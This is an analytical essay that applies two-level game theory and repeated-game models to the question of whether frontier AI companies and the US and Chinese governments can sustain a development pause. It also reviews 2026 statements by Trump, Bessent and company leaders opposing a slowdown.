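# Company restraint and state rivalry in frontier AI: a two-level game

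## What a two-level game is and who plays it in frontier AI

A two-level game is a negotiation in which a government bargains with other governments and with its own country at the same time, and each set of talks limits what is possible in the other. Political scientists developed the idea to explain treaties and economic summits. It also describes a problem facing the companies that build the most capable AI systems. A company can stop its own training run, the long computation that produces a new model, but it cannot stop a rival's. If the rival is in another country, the company's government cannot simply forbid the run either, and that government may want its own companies to go faster. An executive who thinks the work has become too dangerous has to reckon with competitors and officials at home, and with competitors and officials abroad who do not answer to those at home.

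A frontier AI company trains models at or near the highest level of capability. A pause is a temporary stop to a defined activity, such as training or releasing a model. Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Restraint covers both, along with any other delay or limit that a company accepts even though it weakens its competitive position. The lead is how far one country's best models are ahead of another's, measured in months of progress at normal speed. If American models are eight months ahead, and American companies stop for three months while Chinese companies continue at their usual rate, the lead shrinks to five months.

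### The Bonn summit of 1978

The political scientist Robert Putnam's main example in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) was a summit of the large Western economies at Bonn. The world economy was still weak after the first oil shock, and the Carter administration wanted West Germany and Japan to stimulate their economies to help other countries grow. The Germans and the Japanese answered that prudent managers should not have to bail out spendthrifts. Helmut Schmidt, the German chancellor, complained about American oil imports, while Jimmy Carter's energy programme was deadlocked in Congress.

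At Bonn all three governments made concessions. Schmidt agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of national product. Carter promised to lift price controls on domestic oil by the end of 1980, and Takeo Fukuda, the Japanese prime minister, pledged new efforts to reach 7 percent growth. The governments kept nearly all of these promises, although under Carter's plan American oil prices did not reach world levels until October 1981.

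Putnam argues that in each capital a powerful minority already wanted, for domestic reasons, what foreign governments were asking for. Schmidt's office, the Economics Ministry and the trade unions favoured a stimulus but could not overcome the Finance Ministry, the banks and the Free Democrats in the governing coalition. Schmidt posed as reluctant to the end, and only his closest advisers knew that he "let himself be pushed" into a policy he privately favoured. In Tokyo, the trade ministry and its business allies used American pressure against the Ministry of Finance. One disgruntled Finance Ministry insider attributed the outcome to "seventy percent foreign pressure, 30 percent internal politics". American negotiators occasionally invited their foreign counterparts to press Washington harder on oil.

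On this account, foreign pressure was necessary because the minorities were losing at home, but it could not have worked without those minorities to strengthen. The claim about what would have happened without the summit is a counterfactual, as Putnam concedes, and one case cannot settle it. But Schmidt did use a foreign agreement to do something he wanted and could not get through at home. A company executive or official who would like to slow AI development but cannot risk being the only one is in much the same position.

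### Ratification, win-sets and two ways to break a promise

Putnam divides a negotiation into two stages. At Level I, the negotiators bargain with each other and reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each side's constituents separately discuss whether to accept it. Splitting the process into consecutive stages is partly a simplification, since leaders consult at home before they travel and drop proposals they expect their constituents to reject.

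Putnam uses "ratification" for any formal or informal decision at Level II that an agreement needs before it can take effect. A US Senate vote on a treaty is ratification, and so is trade unions' cooperation with an austerity programme that their government has negotiated with the International Monetary Fund. If the unions refuse, ratification has failed, even though nobody has voted. The process need not be democratic. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty. *International Crisis Decisionmaking as a Two-Level Process* (Boyer and Trumbore, 2000) later extended the two-level approach to international crises involving non-democracies as well as democracies, which matters for any application to China.

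A country's win-set is all the Level I agreements that would gain the necessary support at Level II in a yes-or-no decision. Constituents cannot amend the text, because both sides must ratify the same agreement and any change reopens the talks. A deal is possible only where the win-sets overlap, and larger win-sets are more likely to overlap. Before the Falklands war, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements, but one government or the other rejected each of them for domestic reasons.

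Because ratification can fail, Putnam distinguished between two ways of breaking a promise. Voluntary defection is cheating, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where a government could keep its word but gains more by breaking it. Involuntary defection happens when a government means to keep its word but cannot secure the support or compliance it needs at home. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule known as the American Selling Price, but Congress did not ratify the change. At Bonn the leaders seem to have worried mostly about involuntary defection. Their agreement contained no safeguards about who should move first, and Germany and Japan enacted their parts more than six months before Carter acted on oil. Yet whether Carter could deliver was a major issue throughout the talks.

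The two kinds of defection call for different remedies. Inspections and penalties work on a government that is tempted to cheat, but they do little when a government cannot control its own legislature or companies. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside, and a government that has cheated has an incentive to blame its legislature.

### What makes a win-set large or small

Putnam argues that the size of a win-set depends on preferences and coalitions at Level II, domestic institutions, and the negotiators' strategies.

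The preference that matters most is how much constituents would mind having no deal. They compare a proposed agreement with no agreement, and those who can live comfortably without one will accept few terms. For AI, the win-set therefore depends heavily on what people expect from an unrestrained race, and much of the dispute over AI restraint is about that expectation. A legislator who expects the race to end in catastrophe will ratify a wide range of pauses, including some that favour China, while one who expects the United States to win safely will ratify almost none.

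It also matters whether constituents disagree about how much to risk or about what they want. On some issues everybody at home wants the same thing, such as deeper cuts in the enemy's arsenal, and the only quarrel is between hawks and doves over how hard to push. Domestic division then makes agreement harder. On others the interests differ in kind, and division can help. Putnam gives a numerical illustration with two possible agreements, A and B:

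- Suppose 45 percent of constituents prefer A to no deal and no deal to B. Another 45 percent prefer B to no deal and no deal to A. The last 10 percent like B best, then A, and no deal least. Each agreement now beats no deal by 55 to 45, so the negotiator can bring home either.
- Suppose instead that 90 percent prefer A to no deal and no deal to B, with the same last 10 percent. Only A can pass.

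A country is easier to bargain with when its domestic groups want different things from a deal. If American policymakers disagree only about how much risk of falling behind to accept, each extra month of an AI pause loses votes. But unions may want slower automation, security officials may want time to repair vulnerable software, and some companies may want common rules. A longer pause would then gain some votes as it lost others, and Beijing would have the support of American groups that want a pause for their own reasons.

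A country's institutions determine how much domestic support an agreement needs. A treaty needs two-thirds of the US Senate, so thirty-four senators can block one, which narrows the American win-set and makes other governments warier of American promises. Congress has sometimes loosened this constraint. After the American Selling Price affair, a trade act of 1974 guaranteed negotiators a yes-or-no vote without amendments. In exchange, it set up private-sector committees that exposed the affected industries directly to the consequences of their own demands. A president could avoid the treaty procedure by signing a less formal AI agreement, but it would still need ratification in Putnam's wider sense, because the companies would have to comply.

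A leader can enlarge the win-set with side-payments, which are benefits offered to people whose support is in doubt. The Carter White House offered public works projects, among other inducements, to win over wavering senators on the Panama Canal Treaty. A small concession to an undecided group can win more of the needed votes than a large one to the country as a whole. A leader's popularity at home also enlarges the win-set, so negotiators have an interest in each other's popularity. Leaders can also veto a deal that would win approval at home. Putnam cites evidence that perhaps 80 percent of the American public and Senate would have accepted the Versailles Treaty with reservations that Britain and France could also accept, but Woodrow Wilson refused the package.

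Linkage joins separate issues in one bargain. In one form, which Putnam calls synergistic linkage, an international deal creates an option that domestic politics could not produce. For example, most constituents in a country may oppose freeing oil prices, but some would change their vote in return for export jobs. If those jobs depend on faster growth abroad, an international bargain can supply them when a domestic one can't. Nobody's underlying preferences have to change. Similarly, a senator who opposed an AI pause might accept one that came with Chinese concessions on trade.

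Reverberation occurs when pressure or advice from abroad changes domestic opinion. It can persuade the undecided and encourage a domestic minority, as it did in Germany in 1978, but it can also provoke a backlash. Putnam thinks backlash is less common, partly because foreigners hold back when they expect it, but more likely when the audience sees the source as an adversary. He also expects persuasion to work best between countries with close relations, and more often in economic than in military negotiations. An AI agreement between the United States and China would have none of these advantages. An open Chinese appeal for American companies to slow down could well weaken the position of Americans who agree with it.

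A small win-set helps a negotiator get better terms but makes an agreement less likely. The economist Thomas Schelling argued, nearly thirty years before Putnam's article, that a negotiator who visibly cannot make concessions is hard to pressure. During the Panama Canal talks, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that sixty-seven senators would have to accept the result. By the same logic, the envoys of an entrenched dictatorship bargain at a disadvantage because they cannot credibly claim that opinion at home rules out a bad deal.

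### A pause that both leaders want

Suppose the American president and the Chinese leadership both want a joint pause in training the largest models. The United States could ratify any pause of 2 to 6 months, and China any pause of 5 to 12. The win-sets overlap from 5 to 6 months, so both countries could ratify a pause of that length.

Opponents in Washington now organise, and the longest pause the president can get approved falls from 6 months to 4, while Beijing's minimum is still 5. No pause length is acceptable to both sides, although both leaders want a deal as much as before and neither intends to cheat.

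Weaker opposition would have helped the president. If the American maximum had fallen only to 5 months, a 6-month pause would have been ruled out and Beijing would have had to settle for 5 months, which we assume Washington prefers. This gives the president a motive to exaggerate the opposition and Beijing a motive to disbelieve the claim. If Beijing holds out for 6 months when the true limit is 5, the talks fail only because Beijing misjudged that limit. Such errors are common. Putnam reports that the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about each other's domestic politics.

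The two governments might sign a 5-month pause before the opposition has shown its strength, and Congress or the companies might then force an end to it after 4 months. This would be involuntary defection, which Beijing would find hard to distinguish from a trick. A side-payment might prevent it. If some American opponents feared secret Chinese training, and Beijing let inspectors into its data centres, those opponents might support the pause again, which could raise its maximum length back to 5 months. A trade concession worth far more to the American economy would leave the maximum at 4 months if it did nothing for those opponents.

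### Who sits where

In the standard version of the theory, governments play at Level I and everyone else plays at Level II. For an AI agreement, the players at each level would be roughly as follows.

| Player | Level | How it could sink a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of government | I, and the link to II | Refuse to sign, or sign something empty |
| Legislatures | II | Withhold a law, money or consent to a treaty |
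| Security agencies | II | Warn that the other side is cheating, or continue their own projects |
| Frontier AI companies | II | Keep training, in secret or in another country |
| Investors | II | Move money to companies that have not paused |
| Publics | II | Punish leaders who seem to concede too much |

The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI (founded by Elon Musk). The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Zhipu (GLM), and the internet companies ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu. Some of these are listed groups with large businesses outside AI, and others are young firms that depend on investors' money, so a pause of the same length would cost them very different amounts.

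Putnam expects the constituents with the most at stake to have special influence over ratification. The losses from a pause would fall on perhaps a dozen companies, while the benefit, a lower risk of disaster, would be spread over everyone. This favours the companies as long as the subject stays obscure. Wider publicity would bring in other groups, but they would not necessarily help secure a pause. Putnam observes that as an issue becomes more political, it often draws in people who worry less about failure to agree, as seems to have happened over the Panama Canal.

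Each company contains a further level of the game. Putnam allows for chains of ratification, as when European farm policy needed the consent of every member government and each government needed the consent of its coalition. A chief executive who promises a pause needs the support of the board, the investors and the research staff, who can leave for a competitor. Without that support, the company, like a government, can defect involuntarily.

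### Where the fit is poor

Companies hold frontier AI technology. A government that negotiates over tariffs can lower them itself, whatever importers think, but training runs take place in private data centres, directed by people who know things the state does not. Putnam's uncooperative unions are a better comparison for these companies than his senators, because the unions gave or withheld approval through their actions. Unlike a union that openly resists austerity, however, a company might continue training without its government noticing. The win-set therefore depends partly on how well the state can observe and compel its companies. How far the Chinese state and its companies differ from this American pattern is a question about China's domestic politics.

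Putnam's model also leaves out direct communication between Level II players in different countries, which happens in practice. He knew that he was simplifying, noted that the same multinational corporation may sit at more than one domestic table, and left such communication to later research. Evans, Jacobson and Putnam (1993), in *Double-Edged Diplomacy*, applied the theory to eleven sets of cases, from nuclear missiles in Europe to trade disputes and lending by the International Monetary Fund. Knopf (1993) argued in *Beyond two-level games* that the project still concentrated on how heads of government can manipulate the two tables and gave too little attention to what others can initiate. He objected in particular that Evans had ruled out a role for cross-border alliances in security questions.

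Knopf separates three kinds of contact. Transgovernmental contacts run between officials of different states, as when a ministry in one government helps a like-minded faction in another. Transnational contacts link private groups in different countries. Cross-level contacts connect private groups in one country with the government of another. He also adds a third level, for allies. He studied the 1980s negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union over intermediate-range nuclear forces. European protesters influenced the American position partly by pressing their own governments and partly directly, by strengthening certain factions inside the Reagan administration. From this single case, Knopf hypothesized that domestic actors can shape the agenda of a negotiation, and that some forms of contact tend to lead to large changes in what the main parties propose.

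All three kinds have counterparts in AI. Government safety institutes in two countries can compare test results, researchers from rival companies can draft a joint statement on risk, and an American chief executive can lobby officials in Beijing. Allies matter too, because Taiwanese, Dutch, Japanese and South Korean firms make much of the hardware that frontier training depends on, and their governments would have to consent to many kinds of agreement.

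Some evidence points the other way, suggesting that companies side with their home governments. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of a role-playing game in which participants act as governments and AI companies. Blocs typically formed by nationality, with American firms siding with Washington and Chinese firms with Beijing. Players acting as companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Cooperation usually came only when a government imposed it, through a public-private partnership or by nationalising the companies. These findings are three facilitators' recollections of players with no money at risk, so they are better evidence of what informed participants expect of companies than of what companies do. Still, they suggest that cross-border ties could weaken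 just when a race becomes tense.

Putnam's sequence is also hard to apply to frontier AI. In his scheme governments agree first and constituents ratify afterwards, but an AI company can pause before diplomats have met. Doing so may show that restraint is feasible and strengthen those who want it in other countries, but it also gives away something the company's government might have traded for a concession from abroad. A company can also release a new capability that makes every other player less willing to wait. Several companies can reach an understanding among themselves without an agreement at Level I, but it will last only if each expects to gain more from cooperating than from breaking away.

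## A model of a pause agreement between companies with a foreign rival

Game theorists use the repeated prisoner's dilemma to compare what a company would gain by breaking an understanding with a competitor with what it would lose afterwards. In the version below, two companies in the same country repeatedly choose whether to race or hold back. A foreign competitor and the home government then enter one at a time, to separate their effects. The payoffs are illustrative. They put the outcomes in a plausible order, but nobody has measured them, so the resulting thresholds are not forecasts.

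### Two companies and no foreign rival

In each period, say three months, each company chooses between restraint and racing without knowing the other's choice. If both choose restraint, each earns 3. If both race, each earns 1, because they spend heavily and neither gets ahead. If only one races, it earns 5 and the other earns 0.

If the companies play only once, both race. A company that races gets 5 instead of 3 if its competitor holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its competitor races. Each company therefore gets 1, when both could have had 3 by holding back.

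Repetition helps because a company that cheats now can lose the other's cooperation later. Suppose each company shows restraint for as long as the other does, and one breach ends cooperation for good, a rule game theorists call a grim trigger. Let d be the weight a company puts on the next period, so that a payoff of 1 is worth d today if it comes next period, d² if it comes the period after that, and so on. A company with secure finances might have a d of 0.9. One that may run out of money before its next funding round would have a much lower d.

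Write T for the payoff to racing alone, R for joint restraint and P for joint racing. Keeping the agreement for ever is worth

R + dR + d²R + … = R/(1 − d).

Breaking it brings T once and P in every later period, which is worth

T + dP + d²P + … = T + dP/(1 − d).

The company keeps its word if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − d gives R ≥ (1 − d)T + dP, and rearranging gives

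d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is the one-off gain from cheating, and the denominator adds R − P, the loss in each later period, to that gain. With the payoffs above, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At that weight, keeping the agreement and breaking it are both worth 6. At a weight of 0.4, keeping it is worth 5 and breaking it about 5.7, so the agreement fails.

A weight above the threshold makes a pause possible but does not guarantee one. If each company expects the other to race, neither gains by stopping, however patient it is.

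### Adding the foreign rival and the home government

Now suppose a foreign company races whatever the domestic companies do, and takes customers worth 1 from any domestic company that shows restraint. The payoff to joint restraint falls from 3 to 2, and the payoff to showing restraint alone falls to −1. A racing company loses no customers to the foreign company, so T and P don't change. The threshold rises to (5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = 0.75, so companies with a weight of 0.6 can't keep an agreement they could have kept without the foreign rival.

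The home government may respond to foreign competition by rewarding speed. If contracts or subsidies add 1 to the payoff of any company that races, T becomes 6 and P becomes 2. The threshold rises to (6 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 1, which no company can meet because every company gives the future at least slightly less weight than the present. Joint restraint now gives each company the same payoff as joint racing, so the threat to resume the race deters no company from breaking the agreement.

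If the government instead imposes a penalty of 1 on racing, T is 4 and P is 0. The threshold returns to (4 − 2)/(4 − 0) = 0.5, although the foreign company is racing as hard as before.

| Case | T: racing alone | R: joint restraint | P: joint racing | Lowest weight at which restraint holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two domestic companies only | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Foreign rival races | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
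| Foreign rival races, government rewards racing | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 (never holds) |
| Foreign rival races, government penalises racing | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

Foreign racing makes a domestic deal harder to keep, and the home government's response can then break the deal or save it. If a restrained company loses f to the foreign rival and the government pays g for racing, the threshold is (2 + f + g)/4. A penalty for racing is a negative g, so it must be as large as the foreign loss to cancel that loss. A foreign loss of 2 would raise the threshold to 1 even without a government reward.

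Instead of imposing a penalty, the government could pay 1 to each company that holds back, a side-payment in Putnam's sense, and the threshold would again be 0.5. An agreement with the foreign government that stopped the foreign company would have the same effect by removing the loss. Under a penalty, the domestic companies still lose 1 to the foreign company in every period. This may put the government under pressure to drop the penalty, and companies that expect this will give the penalty less weight from the start. The result in the fourth case therefore depends on continued domestic support for the penalty.

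The third case rules out joint restraint, but the companies could still agree to take turns, with one racing while the other waits. Each would earn 6 and −1 in alternate periods, an average of 2.5, and the waiting company would accept this at any weight of 0.75 or more. One company would always be racing, so the country would get no pause.

### Unequal companies, hidden breaches and a last round

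Real companies differ in size, computing power and patience, and the agreement holds only if every company keeps to it. Suppose one company has more chips and could earn 7 by racing alone. With the foreign rival present, its threshold is (7 − 2)/(7 − 1), or about 0.83, while its partner's is still 0.75. If the stronger company falls below its threshold, the agreement fails even if its partner is willing to continue. Differences in patience matter in the same way, because a listed group with large profits from other businesses can wait longer than a start-up that must soon show its investors a better model.

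The model also assumes that everybody sees a breach as soon as it happens. If a company can race in secret for k periods before the other finds out, the condition becomes dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With two periods of secrecy, the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.71 without a foreign rival, and from 0.75 to about 0.87 with one. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found a similar result in a richer model where a company's new capabilities become public only when it deploys them. Over a middle range of disaster risk, slow development survives only if the delay between building and deployment is short enough. They suggest that companies could benefit from embedded evaluators (outside assessors with access close to an employee's), because these would reveal internal progress earlier.

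Better information would also reduce false alarms, which are a problem under the grim trigger because one mistaken accusation ends cooperation for ever. Companies might prefer to race for a few periods after a breach and then resume the pause. In the domestic case, two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating if the weight is at least about 0.62. With a foreign rival, cheating gains a company 3 at once and each period of punishment takes away only 1, so deterring even a very patient company would take at least four periods.

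The assumption of an endless game is harder to defend. If both companies know which round is last, they will race in it, because no later punishment can follow. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they race in that one too, and so on back to the first round. The agreement can survive an uncertain end if the game is likely enough to continue. Suppose a company discounts for time alone at 0.95 per period and thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the contest will still be open next period. Its effective weight on the next period is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, just enough to sustain the agreement against a foreign rival. If that chance falls to 75 percent, the weight drops to about 0.71 and the agreement fails. News that the race may end soon can therefore end a pause even if no payoff has changed.

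### If racing can end in disaster

So far, racing can at worst lose companies money. Suppose instead that each period of domestic racing has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster that ends all later profits for everyone, and that domestic restraint is safe. With the foreign rival still taking 1, the threshold falls from 0.75 to about 0.68, because a company that cheats also puts its own future profits at risk.

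This assumes that the foreign company is too far behind to cause the disaster itself. If its racing creates the same 20 percent risk whatever the domestic companies do, a domestic pause does not reduce the risk. Every later payoff then arrives with a probability of only 0.8, so the condition becomes 0.8d ≥ 0.75, and the threshold for d rises to about 0.94. Fear of disaster supports a domestic pause when the domestic companies are the source of the danger, but makes it harder to keep when a foreign company would create the danger anyway, because the companies have less reason to value future payoffs. The size of the lead therefore matters to the companies' agreement as well as to governments.

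Fudenberg and Koh also studied the domestic half of this problem, with two firms that can change their speed of development at any moment. A safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a constant fraction g of the maximum speed of development, where g is less than 1. When the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster. Each firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and falls at a rate β with its competitor's. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger as the effective hazard, the constant disaster rate that would give perpetual racing the same value to the firms as it has in the model.

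If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), two firms level with the safety threshold cannot sustain lasting restraint in equilibrium. If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, racing at all times is not an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its competitor never does. Between the two values, racing and pacing are both possible, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety progress, higher risk and more patient firms all favour pacing.

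One of their numerical examples falls in the middle range. A firm slightly ahead considers slowing down until its competitor draws level. If the competitor would then slow down too, this leads to permanent safety. If the competitor would keep racing, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing at once, so it races. The firm's decision depends entirely on what it believes its competitor will do next. The model includes no foreign rival or government, although the authors think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

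Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic about voluntary promises. He models three laboratories during a takeoff, the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the laboratories race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, it lasts 69 months and the chance is 6 percent. Gan takes the 75 percent assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When he starts from 25 percent instead, the common rule lowers the chance to about 4 percent.

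In Gan's model, each of three laboratories counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds, and arriving earlier improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. If only one laboratory adopts the slow pace, the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is only 27 percent of the reduction that a common rule would achieve.

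Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold. This follows partly from his assumption that each laboratory chooses one research share for the whole takeoff. No laboratory can then punish a breach by speeding up later, which is what sustains restraint in the repeated game. His conclusion is most convincing if a takeoff would be too fast or too secret for other laboratories to respond. He also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the American president and the heads of six companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so it adds neither a reward nor a penalty for racing to the payoffs in the table above.

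### If the first across the line wins for good

The prospect of a permanent winner undermines the repeated game more than a disaster does. Suppose that a company that races alone for one period reaches a capability that ends the contest, and that winning is worth W. The other company then cannot deter it by threatening to race in later periods, because there are no later periods. With the foreign rival present, a company keeps the agreement only if 2/(1 − d) is at least W. For a patient company with a weight d of 0.9, W can be at most 20, ten times what the company earns from one period of joint restraint. Executives who expect the first company with superhuman AI to dominate its markets for decades would put W far higher.

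*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a one-round race of this type, which the first team to build a transformative AI wins. Each of n teams draws a capability at random between 0 and a number µ, then chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The parameter e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind which team succeeds, and at e = 1 a competitor's success is as bad as a disaster.

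Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/µ, and winning instead of losing to another team is worth s × e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives an equilibrium safety level of s = µ/(en), or full safety if µ is at least en. With two teams, µ = 1 and an enmity of e = 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of a disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the chance is 80 percent. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, both teams take every precaution and the risk is zero.

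A foreign rival would enter this model through enmity, e. Armstrong and colleagues give every pair of teams the same e, but an American company may well mind a Chinese victory more than a victory by its neighbour in San Francisco. A truce between two domestic companies would leave the higher enmity toward the foreign rival in place. Merging them would still reduce the risk, because there would be fewer teams. With µ and e both at 1, going from three teams to two lowers the chance of disaster from about 67 to 50 percent.

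Armstrong and colleagues' least expected result is that information makes the race more dangerous. If the two teams in the example learn their own capabilities, or each other's, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to about 67 percent. In the second case, a leader that sees a competitor close behind cuts its safety to stay in front. This result differs from the finding that transparency helps to sustain a pause because the teams here have no agreement to enforce and no later round in which to respond. They can use the information only to decide how hard to race. For companies that have agreed to a pause, evidence that the others are keeping it is useful, but a detailed ranking of who is closest to the finish might be harmful. Evaluators could in principle report on compliance without publishing the ranking.

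### When a rule against racing helps

A government deciding whether to penalise racing also needs to know whether the penalty would help. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) addresses this question by modelling a race over many rounds. Safe work costs money, and unsafe work is s times as fast (s here stands for speed, not safety). Companies share a modest benefit in every round, and the first to finish wins a much larger prize. A company that always works unsafely loses everything with probability p, and one that works unsafely half the time has half that risk. An inspector may also catch unsafe work in any round, and the company then loses that round's earnings.

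The method is evolutionary, meaning that companies tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more instead of calculating the best reply. Some companies always work safely, some never do, and others begin safely and then copy their opponent's last move. This third strategy is similar to the grim trigger but more forgiving.

When the prize is close and far outweighs the earnings of a single round, the outcome depends on two thresholds for p, the probability that an unsafe company loses its winnings. If all companies cut corners, they finish s times as fast, so safety is better for the group when p is above 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe company also takes the whole prize from any safe company it meets, so imitation spreads safe behaviour only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78.

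When the risk from working unsafely is between 0.33 and 0.78, the companies would all be better off working safely but end up working unsafely, so a rule that enforces safety helps. Above 0.78 they are careful without a rule, and below 0.33 a rule makes them worse off on average. More competitors widen the range in which regulation helps, because a single unsafe company can win. When the prize is far away, Han and colleagues find conditions in which companies take too few risks and a regulator should encourage more.

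The warning against regulation at low risk needs care because Han and colleagues measure welfare by the average payoff of the competitors. They found that their results for a close prize hold when the competitors share the damage of a setback, but they do not count harm to everybody else. A disaster that mainly hurts the public could justify regulation at a risk well below 0.33. The model also leaves out that a national regulator can penalise only companies within its reach. A foreign company that cuts corners may still win the prize, and home companies that see it winning have a reason to copy it or to lobby against the rule.

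### The missing model of companies and states

No model published in 2025 or 2026 seems to solve the companies' game and the governments' game together, though one may exist in this young and scattered literature. Most work models one level at a time. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They show that firms shift towards speed when the same resources are split among more of them, and that in a large enough market firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. A public developer that enters cautiously can improve matters in some circumstances, but the model treats it as another developer, not as a state bargaining with another state. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which continues the line of work that Han and colleagues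 began, also has only companies as players.

In other models, the only players are countries. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) and Tan's *The Suicide Region* treat the race as a contest between the United States and China. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents it as a prisoner's dilemma in which a country that pauses alone loses relative security. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a two-country model of a moratorium, acknowledges in its limitations that there are "countless nested games among the actors within the nations". For example, a ruling party that wants to stay in power may make choices that harm the country in the long run. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) connects developments inside a country to rivalry with an adversary, but it is a causal diagram with no equilibrium to compute.

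Gan comes closest to such a model, in two separate papers. One remedy in the paper on laboratories is for every laboratory to publish its capability findings at once. In the model, none could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. But the paper leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the same findings and might use them to catch up faster.

The companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), models a leading and a following country and assumes that the leader's own laboratories cooperate. Some domestic rules backfire in this model. For example, a monthly ceiling on risk lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe, but it raises the chance of one for the world if the follower keeps racing. The ceiling slows the leader most near the end of the takeoff, when AI models are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up with dangerous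 models of its own.

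## The case that slowing down hands the lead to China

President Donald Trump and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, oppose a slowdown for a broader reason than the risk of catastrophe in Gan's model. They expect the country with the best AI to dominate the others, so they believe American restraint would help China.

Bessent told an audience in Washington on 8 September 2026, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." He said "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI, and The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* reports that he indicated even the large American defence budget would not protect the country. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him on a slowdown: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause."

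The full argument has four premises:

1. AI capability converts into military and economic power.
2. The American lead is short, so a pause could use it up.
3. China would not slow down in return.
4. A country that loses the lead cannot regain it.

If all four premises are true, a country that holds back helps its rival and gains nothing. All four are empirical, but nobody can fully check the third and fourth until a country slows down or falls behind. The conclusion also depends on the value judgement that a Chinese lead would be worse than the dangers a slowdown would reduce. Bessent's "no day after tomorrow" would mean nearly maximum enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, and teams in that model take the fewest precautions when enmity is at its maximum.

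### Who rejected a slowdown in 2026

In May, Trump used this reasoning against a measure much milder than a pause. The White House had prepared an executive order under which developers could voluntarily submit advanced models for federal review before release, but postponed it at the last moment. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that" (Ferguson, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). In June, Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

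The dispute widened on 12 September, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. When reporters asked Trump about a slowdown the next day, he said the United States was ahead and added, "I want to keep it that way, because whoever wins AI wins" (News, *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China*, 2026). On 14 September he wrote on Truth Social that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it (RedState, *Trump*, 2026).

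On 26 September, just after a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also did not want to combine efforts with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (Al Jazeera, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, he told Asian and Pacific leaders that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026).

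Some company leaders took the same side. Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026) describes how Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke to Trump by phone in front of a conference audience in Los Angeles. When Trump said that a slowdown would play into China's hands, Huang answered, "We're not going to let that happen, sir." The next day Huang's advice was to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

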